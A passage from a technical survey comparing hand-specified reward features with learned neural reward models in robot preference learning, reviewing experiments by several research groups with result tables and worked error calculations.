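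The ranking changed in their second benchmark, Binaryworld, where every cell is red or blue. The features are the colours of the nine cells in a 3-by-3 block, and the reward is positive if exactly four are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A fixed weight per cell can't represent this rule, because turning a cell blue should raise the reward if three are already blue but lower it if four are. The Gaussian process also predicted poorly on colour patterns it had not been trained on, out of 2⁹ = 512 in all, because two blocks that differ in a single cell look similar but can have opposite rewards. The network learned the rule from fewer demonstrations. Which flexible model needs less human input therefore depends on whether its assumptions suit the reward.

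In simulation, Bıyık and colleagues trained a Gaussian process and a linear reward model on comparisons, using the same features for both, four for driving and two for tossing an object into a basket. They used information gain to select up to 200 questions separately for each model. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually reached the same accuracy. When the true reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process did better, and the linear model's accuracy varied widely between runs. Each result comes from only five randomly drawn rewards.

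The linear model did worse on the quadratic rewards only because of its feature list. A quadratic function of four features is also a weighted sum of 14 features: the original four, their squares and their six pairwise products. If a designer supplied all 14, the linear model would be correct again, but it would have ten more weights to learn.

Ten people taught a physical Fetch robot a kind of mini-golf. Each person assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets, which the robot couldn't see, and the robot had to learn the reward as a function of its shot speed and angle. The linear reward was a weighted sum of speed and angle, which is highest at an extreme of each. It could therefore never favour a target in the middle without other features, such as the distance to every target.

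Each person answered 15 questions for each method and five random test questions. The Gaussian process correctly predicted 37 of the 50 test answers (74%), and the linear reward predicted 31 (62%). On a nine-point scale, people gave the final shots an average rating of 6.9 for the Gaussian process and 3.4 for the linear reward. A Gaussian process trained on random questions also predicted only 62% of the test answers, though its shots received an average rating of 5.1. These results are some evidence from human participants that choosing the questions helps, which the studies of linear rewards lacked.

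The designers still reduced each trajectory to two or four numbers before learning began, and they fixed some of the golf robot's joints so that it could vary only speed and angle. Bıyık and colleagues think it is often unrealistic to feed whole trajectories to a Gaussian process, because the computation becomes too heavy with many inputs.

### The same task from raw input

Wulfmeier and colleagues also ran both grid worlds without the designer's features. The raw input gave only the object or colour at each cell, so the network had to compute distances and neighbourhoods. They used a five-layer network whose first two layers applied 3-by-3 convolutional filters, which combine each cell with its eight neighbours using the same weights everywhere on the map.

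With learned features, the network needed more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy as with the given features, but its performance approached that level as the number of demonstrations grew. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that the given features were optimal in these toy problems because the true reward was computed directly from them, so learned features could not have done better. They expect learned features to matter more on real data such as images, where hand-specified features lose information.

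Of these experiments, this one most directly measures how much extra human input is needed to learn features, because the tasks, the type of demonstration and the test all stayed the same. The extra amount is probably low for a raw-input network, though, because convolutional filters apply what the network learns about one corner of the map to every other corner. This works only because the map is a regular grid. An ordinary network that takes the coffee robot's 27 numbers as input doesn't have this advantage.

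The difficulty of learning from raw input also depends on the type of input. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) compares reward networks trained directly on raw inputs with rewards built on features that a network had already learned from human-generated data. Direct training required each user to complete ten ranking tasks first. It reached an accuracy of 0.938 on visual inputs, against 0.973 with learned features, and 0.902 against 0.940 on auditory inputs. On movement data it reached only 0.569, against 0.971, because the large network overfitted each user's small set of preferences.

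### Fifteen drivers and one extra feature

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues came closer to a real designer's situation, because real people answered the questions and nobody had defined the true reward beforehand. They started with four hand-specified features of a driving simulation (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions), then added a fifth computed by a network and learned its weight along with the others.

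Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 training questions, of which 70 were used to train the network and 30 to choose among 40 training runs. Each driver also answered the same 75 test questions. The extra feature raised test accuracy by 2% to 21% for every driver except one. If the feature had made no difference and each driver's accuracy had been equally likely to rise or fall, accuracy would rise for at least 14 of the 15 drivers in about one study in 2,000. The smallest gains are only one or two test answers, so the improvement could be chance for some drivers.

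The extra feature helped little for drivers whose answers the four hand-specified features already predicted well. The one driver who didn't benefit had the highest accuracy without it. With only the hand-specified features, the best trajectories were nearly identical for all drivers except one, who had often preferred driving backwards. Adding the extra feature made the trajectories vary more from person to person.

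The learned feature also shows that the designers' heading feature was slightly wrong. They had scored heading with a sine curve, which falls gently as the car turns away from straight ahead and reaches its minimum when the car faces backwards. For the first driver, the network feature peaked sharply at straight ahead and dropped quickly to its lowest value on either side. That driver's answers seem to reflect a dislike of even moderate turns that no weight on the sine curve could express.

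However, Katz and colleagues chose the training questions using the hand-specified model, so the questions were not suited to the network. For each question, they drew two plausible but different sets of weights and showed drivers the best trajectory for each. They preferred this to choosing questions by information gain, which in one case had produced a choice between repeated crashes and leaving the road to drive backwards. The test questions also showed trajectories that were optimal for some weighting of the four features. If a driver cared about something unrelated to these features, few of the questions would have been designed to reveal it. This probably limited what the network learned during training, and the experiment doesn't show how well the learned feature works on other kinds of driving.

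The designers also helped the network by choosing its inputs. The full state consists of eight numbers that give the position, heading and speed of both cars. The network received four: the robot car's sideways position, heading and speed, and its distance from the other car. The designers computed the distance themselves because the car's position along the road is not very informative on its own. But distance doesn't indicate which car is ahead, so the learned feature couldn't distinguish being in front of the other car from being behind it. After Katz and colleagues added a fifth input based on the gap between the cars and their relative speed, the first driver's feature favoured being in front.

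The study shows that 100 comparisons can be enough to improve a good feature list, but it doesn't show that they are enough to replace one. Katz and colleagues suspect that a reward made only of network features might need too much data to avoid overfitting. A linear model with four weights has little to gain from the last few dozen answers, while a network can still use them, so the hand-specified features might have performed best with only 20 answers per driver.

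### Removing a feature on purpose

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a full reward network with surprisingly little input. Their method gets many training examples from each demonstration or correction. It takes the person's trajectory ξ and bends it into nearby alternatives,

ξ̂ = ξ + Mλ

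where λ is random noise and M is a matrix that makes the changes smooth. The network then learns to give the person's trajectory a higher reward than each alternative, using the Bradley–Terry formula. These additional comparisons cost the person nothing, but they rest on the assumption that she would reject the alternatives. If her hand drifted a little towards the laptop, the network would learn to prefer the drift.

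In the first test, 15 simulated people taught an arm to carry coffee, either low over the table or around a laptop. Each gave six inputs: two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. The network's regret, the reward it lost compared with the ideal trajectory, did not differ significantly from that of a linear method with all the relevant features (p = 0.548). This doesn't show that the two were equally good, because the test had only 15 simulated people. The network's regret was significantly higher when the six inputs were of only one or two kinds.

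Mehta and Losey then varied how many of the relevant features the robot had. Ten simulated people gave one demonstration and 19 corrections for each of three tasks: staying close to the table, avoiding a laptop and keeping a cup upright. The reward in each task depended on the distance to the goal and one other feature, such as the angle of the cup. They compared the network with two other methods, Coactive and FERL. Coactive learned weights on the features it had. FERL, developed by Bobu and colleagues, first learns missing features from separate demonstrations, and it had outperformed deep inverse reinforcement learning in their own tests. The network also received any available features as inputs.

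When the robot knew both features, the network matched the other methods on the table task, had higher regret than FERL on the laptop task, and did worse than both methods on the cup task. When the robot knew only the distance to the goal, the network did better than both methods on the laptop and cup tasks. On the table task, it did better than FERL but not Coactive (p = 0.074). When the robot knew neither feature, the network did best on all three tasks. The total of 20 inputs excludes the ten demonstrations FERL received for each missing feature.

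A larger simulation used one demonstration and ten comparisons from each of 500 simulated people, whose rewards were random weighted sums of three features. The network had no features. DemPref, a Bayesian method that learns weights, did better than the network when it had all three features. When one feature was missing, the network did better, and DemPref got worse as it received more answers.

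For example, the person teaching the coffee robot picks trajectory A over B because A stays farther from the laptop, even though A is higher and she prefers low paths. A robot without the distance feature infers from her choice that she likes height. If paths farther from the laptop also tend to be higher in later questions, her answers will make the robot more confident in this wrong inference.

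These results follow closely from the setup. Some tests used a correct list of features, and others left one feature out. In the three-task experiment, the missing feature was the one the task was named after. Real lists may fail less badly, for example by using a slightly wrong curve for heading. Mehta and Losey also ran a study with 15 real people, but it compared their network only with other methods that use no features, so their evidence comparing features with networks comes entirely from simulated people.

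### Features that are nearly right

A feature may matter only in some situations. Distance from a stove, for example, is unimportant while the stove is cold. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) used a small network to adjust each hand-specified feature to the situation, then learned a weighted sum of the adjusted features. They trained this network by asking a simulated person in which of two states the robot better respected a single feature. They compared this method with networks that learned a shared representation from general preference questions.

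Both methods learned their representations from 100 questions when the situation affected one feature, and from 300 when it affected all three. They then learned ten new rewards. With the first 5 to 10 preference questions, the adjusted features gave up to 15% better accuracy, and Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report that the networks needed ten times as many questions to match them. The advantage was smaller when the situation affected all three features.

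The factor of ten leaves out the questions asked beforehand. If one method needs 10 questions for a new reward and the other needs 100, the totals for a single reward are 110 and 200 when 100 questions were asked beforehand, or 310 and 400 when 300 were. The ratio of the totals approaches ten only when many rewards share the same representation.

The simulated person's reward was a weighted sum of correctly adjusted features, so the method was again guaranteed to have the right structure. When only one feature depended on the situation, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also assumed that the user could tell which one it was, and asked all 100 questions about it. In a separate study, 12 people could teach such adjustments, with little improvement between 50 and 100 answers, but the study did not include the networks used for comparison.

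In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill had two language models discuss a task description and write a few features as computer code. The method then learned weights for these features from comparisons of imagined outcomes, such as fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown versus more cases under a looser one. The true rewards for pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway driving could be non-linear, and the written features didn't have to be able to express them.

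When programs computed the answers from the true reward, the method used preference labels as efficiently as a baseline that compared real trajectories. This suggests that a short feature list can work even when it isn't tailored to the true reward. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mainly tested whether imagined trajectories can replace real ones, and none of the answers came from people.

### Results side by side

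In the table, a feature list is "correct by construction" if the experimenters defined the true reward as a function of those features. "Not as a weighted sum" means the list contained the necessary information, but no weighted sum of its features could express the correct reward.

| Study | Kind of input | Amount | Winner | Features correct by construction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulfmeier and colleagues, Objectworld | Simulated demonstrations | Varied | Gaussian process with few, level with the network later; linear reward last | Yes, but not as a weighted sum |
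| Wulfmeier and colleagues, Binaryworld | Simulated demonstrations | Varied | Network on the given features | Yes, but not as a weighted sum |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues, raw input | Simulated demonstrations | Varied | Given features with few, nearly level later | Yes |
| Bıyık and colleagues, linear truth | Simulated comparisons | Up to 200 | Linear reward at first, level later | Yes |
| Bıyık and colleagues, quadratic truth | Simulated comparisons | Up to 200 | Gaussian process | Yes, but not as a weighted sum |
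| Bıyık and colleagues, mini-golf | Comparisons from 10 people | 15 per method | Gaussian process | No, people set the scores; a weighted sum could not favour middle targets |
| Katz and colleagues | Comparisons from 15 people | 70 for training, 30 for validation | Four features plus a network feature, for 14 of 15 people | No |
| Mehta and Losey, three kinds of input | Simulated demonstrations, corrections and preferences | 6 | No significant difference | Yes |
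| Mehta and Losey, all features known | Simulated demonstration and corrections | 20 | Features on the cup task, mixed on the laptop task, no significant difference on the table task | Yes |
| Mehta and Losey, one feature missing | Simulated demonstration and corrections | 20, plus 10 for FERL | Network on two of three tasks | No, one removed |
| Mehta and Losey, all features known | Simulated demonstration and comparisons | 11 | Features | Yes |
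| Mehta and Losey, one feature missing | Simulated demonstration and comparisons | 11 | Network | No, one removed |
| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | Simulated comparisons | 100 or 300 beforehand, then more for each reward | Adjusted features | Yes, after adjustment |

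## Learning the features from other data first

In the experiments that compared both approaches, hand-specified features usually outperformed networks when the list was right but usually did worse when a feature was missing. A robot can also learn its features before it learns a reward, using data that already exists or is easier to collect than comparisons. The person then has to teach only how those features combine. How much human input this saves depends on where the earlier data came from and whether it contains what the person cares about.

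### Teaching one feature at a time

In FERL, which Bobu and colleagues developed and Mehta and Losey used as a baseline, the person teaches each feature directly. She does this with feature traces, which are motions along which one feature falls steadily. To teach the laptop feature, she holds the robot arm over the middle of the laptop and leads it away until she is comfortable with the distance. This teaches closeness, which is highest above the laptop and reaches zero 0.3 metres away. A negative weight on closeness has the same effect as a positive weight on distance.

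She never has to put a number on closeness, because the method uses only the order of the states. In a trace with n + 1 states, every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one, which gives n(n + 1)/2 ordered pairs. The average trace in the experiments had 31 states, so it gave 465 pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650. A small network φ then learns the feature from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to feature values instead of rewards:

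P(s has more of the feature than s′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(φ(s) − φ(s′))))

The 465 pairs carry much less information than 465 independent comparisons. They all come from a single path across the desk, and once the network orders the 30 neighbouring pairs correctly, it also orders the other 435 correctly. But the robot still learns far more about closeness from one sweep of the arm than it would from one yes-or-no answer.

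The order of states within each trace doesn't determine how values compare across traces. The network could assign one trace values that fall from 10 to 5 and another values that fall from 3 to 0, and still order every pair within a trace correctly. Bobu and colleagues therefore assume that all traces start at the feature's highest value and end at its lowest. They train the network to give any two starting states, or any two end states, equal values. Ten traces yield only 90 of these pairs, so they give them extra weight in training. A person who starts a trace halfway can indicate this with a percentage.

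An expert taught a physical robot arm six features this way, and Bobu and colleagues compared each feature's error with that of an untrained network. Four traces were enough for height above the table and for closeness to the laptop. The hardest feature had a high value above either of two objects and a somewhat lower value on the line between them. With ten traces, the network learned its general shape but missed the finer structure. When Bobu and colleagues limited the input to the nine relevant coordinates, for the hand and the two objects, the network learned the finer structure too. Irrelevant inputs therefore mean that more traces are needed to learn even a single feature.

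For the same reason, the designers had to prepare the raw state carefully. The 27 numbers are position coordinates, and the rotation matrix of the hand adds nine more. The seven joint angles would describe the arm with fewer numbers, but computing the positions from the angles beforehand improved the features and reduced the data they needed. Training on all 36 numbers at once made two of the six features much worse, so Bobu and colleagues separated positions from orientations by hand for the main results. They also tried an automatic rule, which trained a network on each group of inputs with half of the traces and kept the network that did better on the other half. The rule picked the right group in about 85% of experiments, and the learned feature was worse when it picked the wrong one.

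### From taught features to a reward

Bobu and colleagues then compared FERL with a deep reward network trained on demonstrations. The true reward depended on height alone, on height and the laptop, or on those two and the distance from a person. FERL received up to 10 traces per feature, plus one, two or three demonstrations for learning the weights. The deep network received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations.

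For the three-feature reward, FERL used 33 inputs and the deep network used 30. But a demonstration had 64 states on average, about twice as many as a trace, so FERL learned from roughly 1,120 states and the deep network from 1,920. The expert also tried to make the network's demonstrations informative by varying the starting points and devoting some runs to each feature and each combination of features.

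When only height mattered, the deep network eventually learned a good reward, and the motions it produced were as good as FERL's. With two or three features, FERL's reward was closer to the true one and led to better motions. The deep network learned roughly where the laptop and the person were, but not how to trade off the features.

These true rewards were equally weighted sums of exactly the features that the expert had taught. FERL therefore started with the right structure, as did methods given correct hand-specified feature lists in other experiments. The result measures how much it helps to teach the robot the relevant features when the teacher knows what they are.

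Having few weights to learn doesn't explain FERL's advantage. Bobu and colleagues also fitted weights for one to ten random features, each the output of an untrained network. This version did worse than the deep network on all three rewards. Adding random features helped on the height task, but never enough to match the deep network.

A robot that already has some features can use a push to detect that one is missing. It computes the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Suppose it knows only height and tilt, and a person shoves the arm sideways, away from a laptop. The shove barely changes either feature, and a much gentler push would have had the same effect on them, so the person was probably correcting something else. The robot then stops and asks for traces. In tests with one missing feature, FERL's reward was closer to the truth than that of a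 deep network that also had the known features, whatever the amount of data. The network's error did not fall steadily as it received more demonstrations.

The results with novices were mixed. Because of the pandemic, the study used a simulated arm, which 12 people with technical backgrounds dragged with a mouse to teach features. Each gave ten traces for height, the laptop and the distance from a person. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's, and the gap to the expert's was not statistically significant (p = .096). FERL still beat the deep network when a novice taught one missing feature and the robot knew the others. But when novices had taught all three, the reward added up the errors in each feature, and FERL had no significant advantage.

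This was a hard test for the novices because the deep network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm. But the novices also had help from an expert, who gave the pushes and demonstrations that set the weights, and from the experimenters, who told them which features to teach. A person at home would first have to work out what bothers her about the robot's motion, and some features, such as comfort, may be too vague to demonstrate.

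### Asking which motions are alike

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) learn features without anyone having to name them. They show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most similar. Two motions that both stay low and far from the laptop should count as similar even if one swings left and the other right. There are three possible answers, so each carries up to 1.6 bits, but this information is about the features, not how much the person values them.

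The method, also called SIRL, trains a network that turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. Similar trajectories should get similar lists. If she picks A and B as the similar pair and leaves out C, the error for that answer is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0)

plus the same expression with A and B exchanged. Here d is the squared distance between two lists and α is a margin. With α = 1, suppose d(A, B) is 0.5. If d(A, C) is 2, the expression is zero and nothing changes. If d(A, C) is only 1, the expression is 0.5, and training pulls A and B together and pushes C away.

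SIRL then freezes these features and trains a reward on top of them from ordinary comparisons. That reward is a network, with layers of 1,024 units in the robot-arm experiment, so the last stage still trains more than a handful of weights.

In simulation, SIRL had to recover four features that it was not given. The two environments were a 5-by-5 grid with 19 inputs per trajectory and an arm like the coffee robot with 2,037 inputs per trajectory (21 states of 97 numbers each). In the grid, 100 similarity answers were enough to help. For the arm, 100 were too few, but 500 and 1,000 gave an advantage. Each test then used the learned features to train 20 new rewards, with 10 to 190 comparisons per reward. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL's rewards predicted unseen preferences better than those of every alternative in both environments.

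One alternative method used the same number of answers to preference comparisons and took its features from the reward network trained on them. These features were often worse than random ones. If a person cares little about the laptop, her preferences reveal little about it, and a network trained on them may learn something that only correlates with what she likes. Collecting preferences from many people should help, but when the total number of answers is fixed, each person answers fewer questions. In the grid, preferences from 50 simulated people led to worse features than preferences from 10.

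Another alternative learned features from the trajectories alone, without human input. It used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. This gave SIRL a useful starting point in the grid but made SIRL worse on the arm, with its many correlated inputs.

The benefit was much smaller with people. In the SIRL user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm, and Bobu and colleagues trained one set of features on all 1,000 answers. These features predicted the two true features, height and distance from the laptop, about twice as well as features from an untrained network did. After 70 comparisons from each person, SIRL also predicted that person's remaining answers better than a network that started from random features (p = .025). In the simulations, that baseline worked better when training could still change its random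 features, and this version is close to end-to-end reward learning.

Features trained on nine people's answers worked about as well for a tenth person. So other people can answer the similarity questions in advance, at least when everyone pays attention to the same things. The participants here probably did, because the experimenters had described both features to all of them.

Some participants judged similarity differently depending on the camera angle. Others didn't know how to weigh similar heights against different distances. Someone who cares mostly about the laptop may give distance more weight, so her similarity answers would depend partly on her preferences.

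### Features from motion that nobody labelled

Recorded motion contains information about the world even if nobody has rated it. Self-supervised learning extracts this information by training a network on tasks whose answers are in the recording, such as predicting what happens next. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) applied it to five Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, using only 12 demonstrations per game. Ranking the demonstrations by quality gave 12 × 11/2 = 66 comparisons per game.

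Brown and colleagues' network reduces each game state to 64 numbers. It is trained to identify which action led from one state to the next, predict the next state, estimate how much time separates two states, and reconstruct the image. Identifying the action requires only information about the agent's own movement, while estimating the time requires some measure of long-term progress. They also trained the network on the 66 comparisons, so the features depend partly on human judgement. Combining the two kinds of training worked better than using either alone.

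They then froze the features and made the reward a weighted sum of them. This leaves 64 weights to learn, and the robot can keep a belief over them as it would with hand-specified features. Each feature's total along a demonstration is fixed, so the method computes it once and reuses it for every candidate set of weights. A laptop drew 100,000 samples from the belief in about five minutes, while a standard Bayesian method would have needed more than ten hours of reinforcement learning to draw one.

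A complete ranking of 12 demonstrations carries at most log₂(12!) ≈ 29 bits, too few to determine 64 weights. Agents trained on the average reward under the belief still scored higher than the best demonstration in all five games. An earlier method, T-REX, had trained a whole reward network on the same 12 demonstrations. The agents with frozen features scored higher than T-REX's in three games (5,505 against 3,336 in Beam Rider, for example) and lower in two (488 against 587 in Enduro, for example). On this evidence, frozen features don't clearly reduce the number of demonstrations needed for good play.

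The clearer benefit of learning the features first was that a few more rankings could correct the reward. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A policy that never launches the ball scores nothing, but the learned reward predicted a return of 41 for it, against 14 for the best of four partly trained policies, probably because the reward favored long games. The method also misjudged an excellent policy that scored 401. Its average prediction for this policy was high, but its pessimistic estimate, the 5th percentile of the belief, was −370, because the best demonstration had scored only 32 and none showed the top rows of bricks. Brown and colleagues then added one run of each policy to the ranking, with the excellent one at the top and the idle one at the bottom. The average prediction for the idle policy fell to −5, and the pessimistic estimate for the excellent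 one rose to 289.

The demonstrations in this experiment were ranked by the true game score, so people may need to rank more than 12 demonstrations to get the same result. As with hand-specified features, rankings can teach only preferences that some weighted sum of the 64 features can express.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, train the features on all the motion that the agent produces during training. PEBBLE trains its reward network only on labelled segments. Fifty comparisons of 50-step segments cover at most 5,000 steps, a small part of the agent's experience. Metcalf and colleagues' network turns a state and an action into a list of features. One simple layer uses this list to predict the features of the next state, and another uses it to compute the reward.

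The method updates the features before each labelling session, so they keep up with the agent's changing behaviour. Fitting the final layer requires human input, which can also adjust the features. One version, distillation, trains the predicted features to match the actual ones. The other, contrastive, also trains the predicted features to differ from those of other states.

Each score below is an agent's return divided by the return of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training, so an agent that learns quickly can score above 1. A program gave all the labels and made no errors.

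| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With distillation | With contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walking on two legs | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Walking on four legs | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Walking on four legs | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Running | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Running | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
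| Pressing a button | 10,000 | 0.66 | Collapsed | 0.65 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.21 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.28 | Collapsed | 0.47 |

Metcalf and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method does as well with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500 on the first three tasks. The averages support this only for walking on four legs, where 0.65 with 50 labels exceeds 0.56 with 500. On the other two tasks, the better version with 50 labels falls fairly close below PEBBLE with 500 (0.66 against 0.74, and 0.70 against 0.86). The gain at 50 labels is still large but uneven. Contrastive training did slightly worse than plain PEBBLE at 50 labels on four legs, while a competing method without such features reached 0.83.

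The gains were smaller on the two manipulation tasks, and the distillation version collapsed on both. In collapse, a common failure of this kind of training, the network gives every state nearly the same features, which it can then predict almost perfectly. Walking may suit the method because its reward depends largely on how the body moves, which the network also has to predict. The coffee task suits it less because the arm moves the same way whether or not a laptop lies beneath it, so a network could predict very well how the arm moves without representing its distance from the laptop.

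### Starting from ten other rewards

Hejna and Sadigh start from comparisons on other tasks. Their method trains a whole reward network on these and leaves all its parameters free to change on the new task. It uses meta-learning, which means training a model so that it can learn new tasks quickly. The starting parameters θ are the ones that minimise

sum over earlier tasks i of Lᵢ(θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ))

where Lᵢ is the network's error on the comparisons from task i. The expression in brackets is θ after one small training step on that task. The method therefore doesn't look for a single reward that fits every earlier task, which would be impossible when one task opens a drawer and another closes it. It looks for a starting point from which a little training produces a good reward for any of them.

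Hejna and Sadigh trained the network on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, and tested it on six others. A program labeled between 200 comparisons (for closing a window or a door) and 2,500 (for sweeping an object into a hole), about a twentieth of PEBBLE's budgets. On every task except pressing a button, the agents eventually did as well as agents trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few labels. On three of the tasks, half as many comparisons gave nearly the same performance.

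After each labelling session, the method returns to the starting parameters and adapts them to all the answers so far. A version that continued training from session to session did worse. As the agent encounters new situations, the reward that best fits the answers shifts, and restarting lets the network use the early and late answers equally.

With so few questions to answer, people could give the labels. In the main trials, one user who knew the field answered between 36 and 100 questions on each of four simulated tasks. With 64 answers, the agent learned to close a window, but PEBBLE did not. PEBBLE made more progress on closing a door, probably because an arm can shut a door by slamming into it. The pretrained reward favored grasping the handle first, which Hejna and Sadigh give as an example of pretraining that constrains the new reward too much.

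Four users also taught a simulated two-jointed arm to reach an unknown point, with 48 answers for each method. The pretrained reward did better for all four. Its performance began to fall when a user's answers matched the true reward less than 75% of the time.

After training in simulation with a program giving the answers, the pretrained method ended closer to its target than PEBBLE in all four tests on a physical arm. In the two reaching tests, its average distances from the target were 6.1 and 5.6 centimetres, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 for PEBBLE. Hejna and Sadigh had defined success as ending within 2.5 centimetres of the target, so neither method met that standard on average.

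The new tasks mostly resembled the earlier ones. In a running experiment, the network trained on ten target speeds between 0.25 and 2.75 metres per second and then on a new target of 1.5. It needed about 100 answers to learn the new target, while PEBBLE was still far from learning it with 1,000. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better for a task far outside the earlier range.

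### Who pays for the earlier data

The twentyfold reduction in labels does not count the labels used for pretraining. Hejna and Sadigh used ten Meta-World tasks, each with 25 variations in object positions, and 6,000 comparisons per variation, for a total of 1.5 million. At three to five seconds per answer, people would have needed between 1,250 and 2,080 hours to label them, but a program computed the answers from reward functions that the benchmark's designers had already written. The human input was therefore the writing of rewards for ten tasks, work that reward learning is meant to replace.

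If people had to give the earlier labels, the average cost of a task would be

(earlier labels / number of new tasks) + labels per new task

Opening a drawer took 1,000 labels with the pretrained reward and 25,000 with PEBBLE, a difference of 24,000. It would take 63 such tasks to save as many labels as the 1.5 million used earlier. For an easier task, where the pretrained reward cuts the labels from 4,000 to 200, it would take 395. These task counts are probably too high, since Hejna and Sadigh had no reason to limit the free labels and didn't test how few would be enough.

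| Method | Earlier data | Who or what supplied it | Left to learn | Input for a new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces, Bobu and colleagues | 10 traces per feature | One expert, or novices | One weight per feature | 1 to 3 demonstrations |
| Similarity questions, Bobu and colleagues | 1,000 answers | Ten people, 100 answers each | A network on the learned features | 70 comparisons |
| Frozen features, Brown and colleagues | None beyond the task's own demonstrations | – | 64 weights | 12 ranked demonstrations |
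| Dynamics-aware features, Metcalf and colleagues | The agent's own motion | A simulator | A final layer, with adjustments to the features | 50 to 10,000 comparisons |
| Meta-learned reward, Hejna and Sadigh | 1.5 million comparisons on ten tasks | Programs that used existing rewards | Adjustments to a whole network | 200 to 2,500 comparisons from a program, or 64 to 100 from a person |

The person who gives feature traces is often the one who later uses the learned features, so how much input she saves depends on how often she wants a different reward. Teaching three features takes her 30 traces, and each reward built on them takes about three demonstrations. Five different rewards would therefore take about 45 inputs in total, while a deep network trained on 30 demonstrations for each would take 150. For a single reward the totals are about 33 and 30, so any advantage would have to come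 from shorter inputs and better results.

Similarity answers can be shared among users as well as reused across rewards. If 1,000 answers are enough for a robot, ten users could give 100 each, or a hundred users could give ten each, and later users would not have to give any. Bobu and colleagues compare SIRL to a foundation model, a large model that many users adapt to their own purposes. The comparison holds only if users care about the same features. If only one person minds how fast the cup moves past her face, other people may answer that fast and slow motions are alike, and the frozen features may then leave out speed.

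The motion that Metcalf and colleagues use takes no human time to collect in a simulator. On a physical robot, someone has to supervise it, but the robot would have made most of those movements anyway to train its policy. The frozen Atari features need no outside data, so each game has to supply its own data.

The cost of training image and language models is spread over far more users, most of them outside robotics. But PreferenceEKF still needed early labels from the new task, even with a pretrained image network. With the features that language models wrote for Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a person can also read the list and see what is missing.

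Rewards built on the same frozen features all miss whatever those features leave out. If the data used to learn the features never varied the laptop's position, every reward may ignore it, however many comparisons each user gives. Someone then has to teach the missing feature, and four traces from an expert were enough for one as simple as closeness to a laptop.

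## Which costs fall with more data and which remain

The neural network bound's split between estimation error and approximation error applies to every reward learner, and only estimation error shrinks as people answer more questions. Hand-specified features keep estimation error low from the start, but their approximation error depends on how good the list of features is. An end-to-end network usually has low approximation error but high estimation error at first. More comparisons can't make up for a missing feature, but a person can teach it to the learner.

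Two other problems are hard to classify as either falling with more data or remaining. A learned reward can match almost all of a person's answers and still fail once a policy optimises it. Training the policy also takes environment steps, which extra labels don't replace.

### Where the two curves cross

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after n comparisons a reward built on hand-specified features has an error of 0.05 + 4/n, and a network trained on raw states has an error of 400/n. The 0.05 is approximation error from features missing from the hand-specified set. The other terms are estimation error, which falls in proportion to 1/n, as in the bound for linear rewards. The 4 and 400 can be read as the number of unknowns each method has to estimate.

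| Comparisons | Features with 0.05 missing | Features with 0.025 missing | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 4.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.400 |
| 7,920 | 0.051 | 0.026 | 0.051 |
| 15,840 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

The curves cross where 0.05 = 396/n, which gives n = 7,920. If the designer finds half of what was missing, the approximation error falls to 0.025 and the crossing point doubles to 15,840. A few hours of design work could therefore be worth thousands of comparisons. If the feature list leaves nothing out, the network's error stays higher at every n.

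The network needs more comparisons than the features do, by a factor that depends on the target error. To reach an error of 0.1, the features need 80 comparisons and the network needs 4,000, or 50 times as many. To reach 0.06, the features need 400 and the network needs about 6,700, or about 17 times as many. Only the network can reach 0.05, which takes 8,000 comparisons.

A real network's error may not follow such a curve. The proven rates for networks are slower than 1/n, and the crossing point is very sensitive to the rate. If the network's error were 20/√n, it would match the invented curve at 400 comparisons but would not fall to the features' error level until about 160,000. Halving the missing part would then quadruple the crossing point to about 640,000. The network also has its own approximation error if the raw state omits something the person cares about.

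A more basic problem is that such curves show the average error on situations like those in the data. A policy can reach different situations, as the Pong agent did, and the error there may rise while the measured error falls.

### Confidence in the wrong weights

Suppose the coffee robot has only the height feature. The person's weights are still −1 on height and 4 on distance from the laptop. She compares several pairs of paths, and in each pair one path is 1 higher and 0.5 farther from the laptop. Her reward for the higher path is greater by 1, so she picks it about 73% of the time. The robot starts undecided between weights of +1 and −1 on height.

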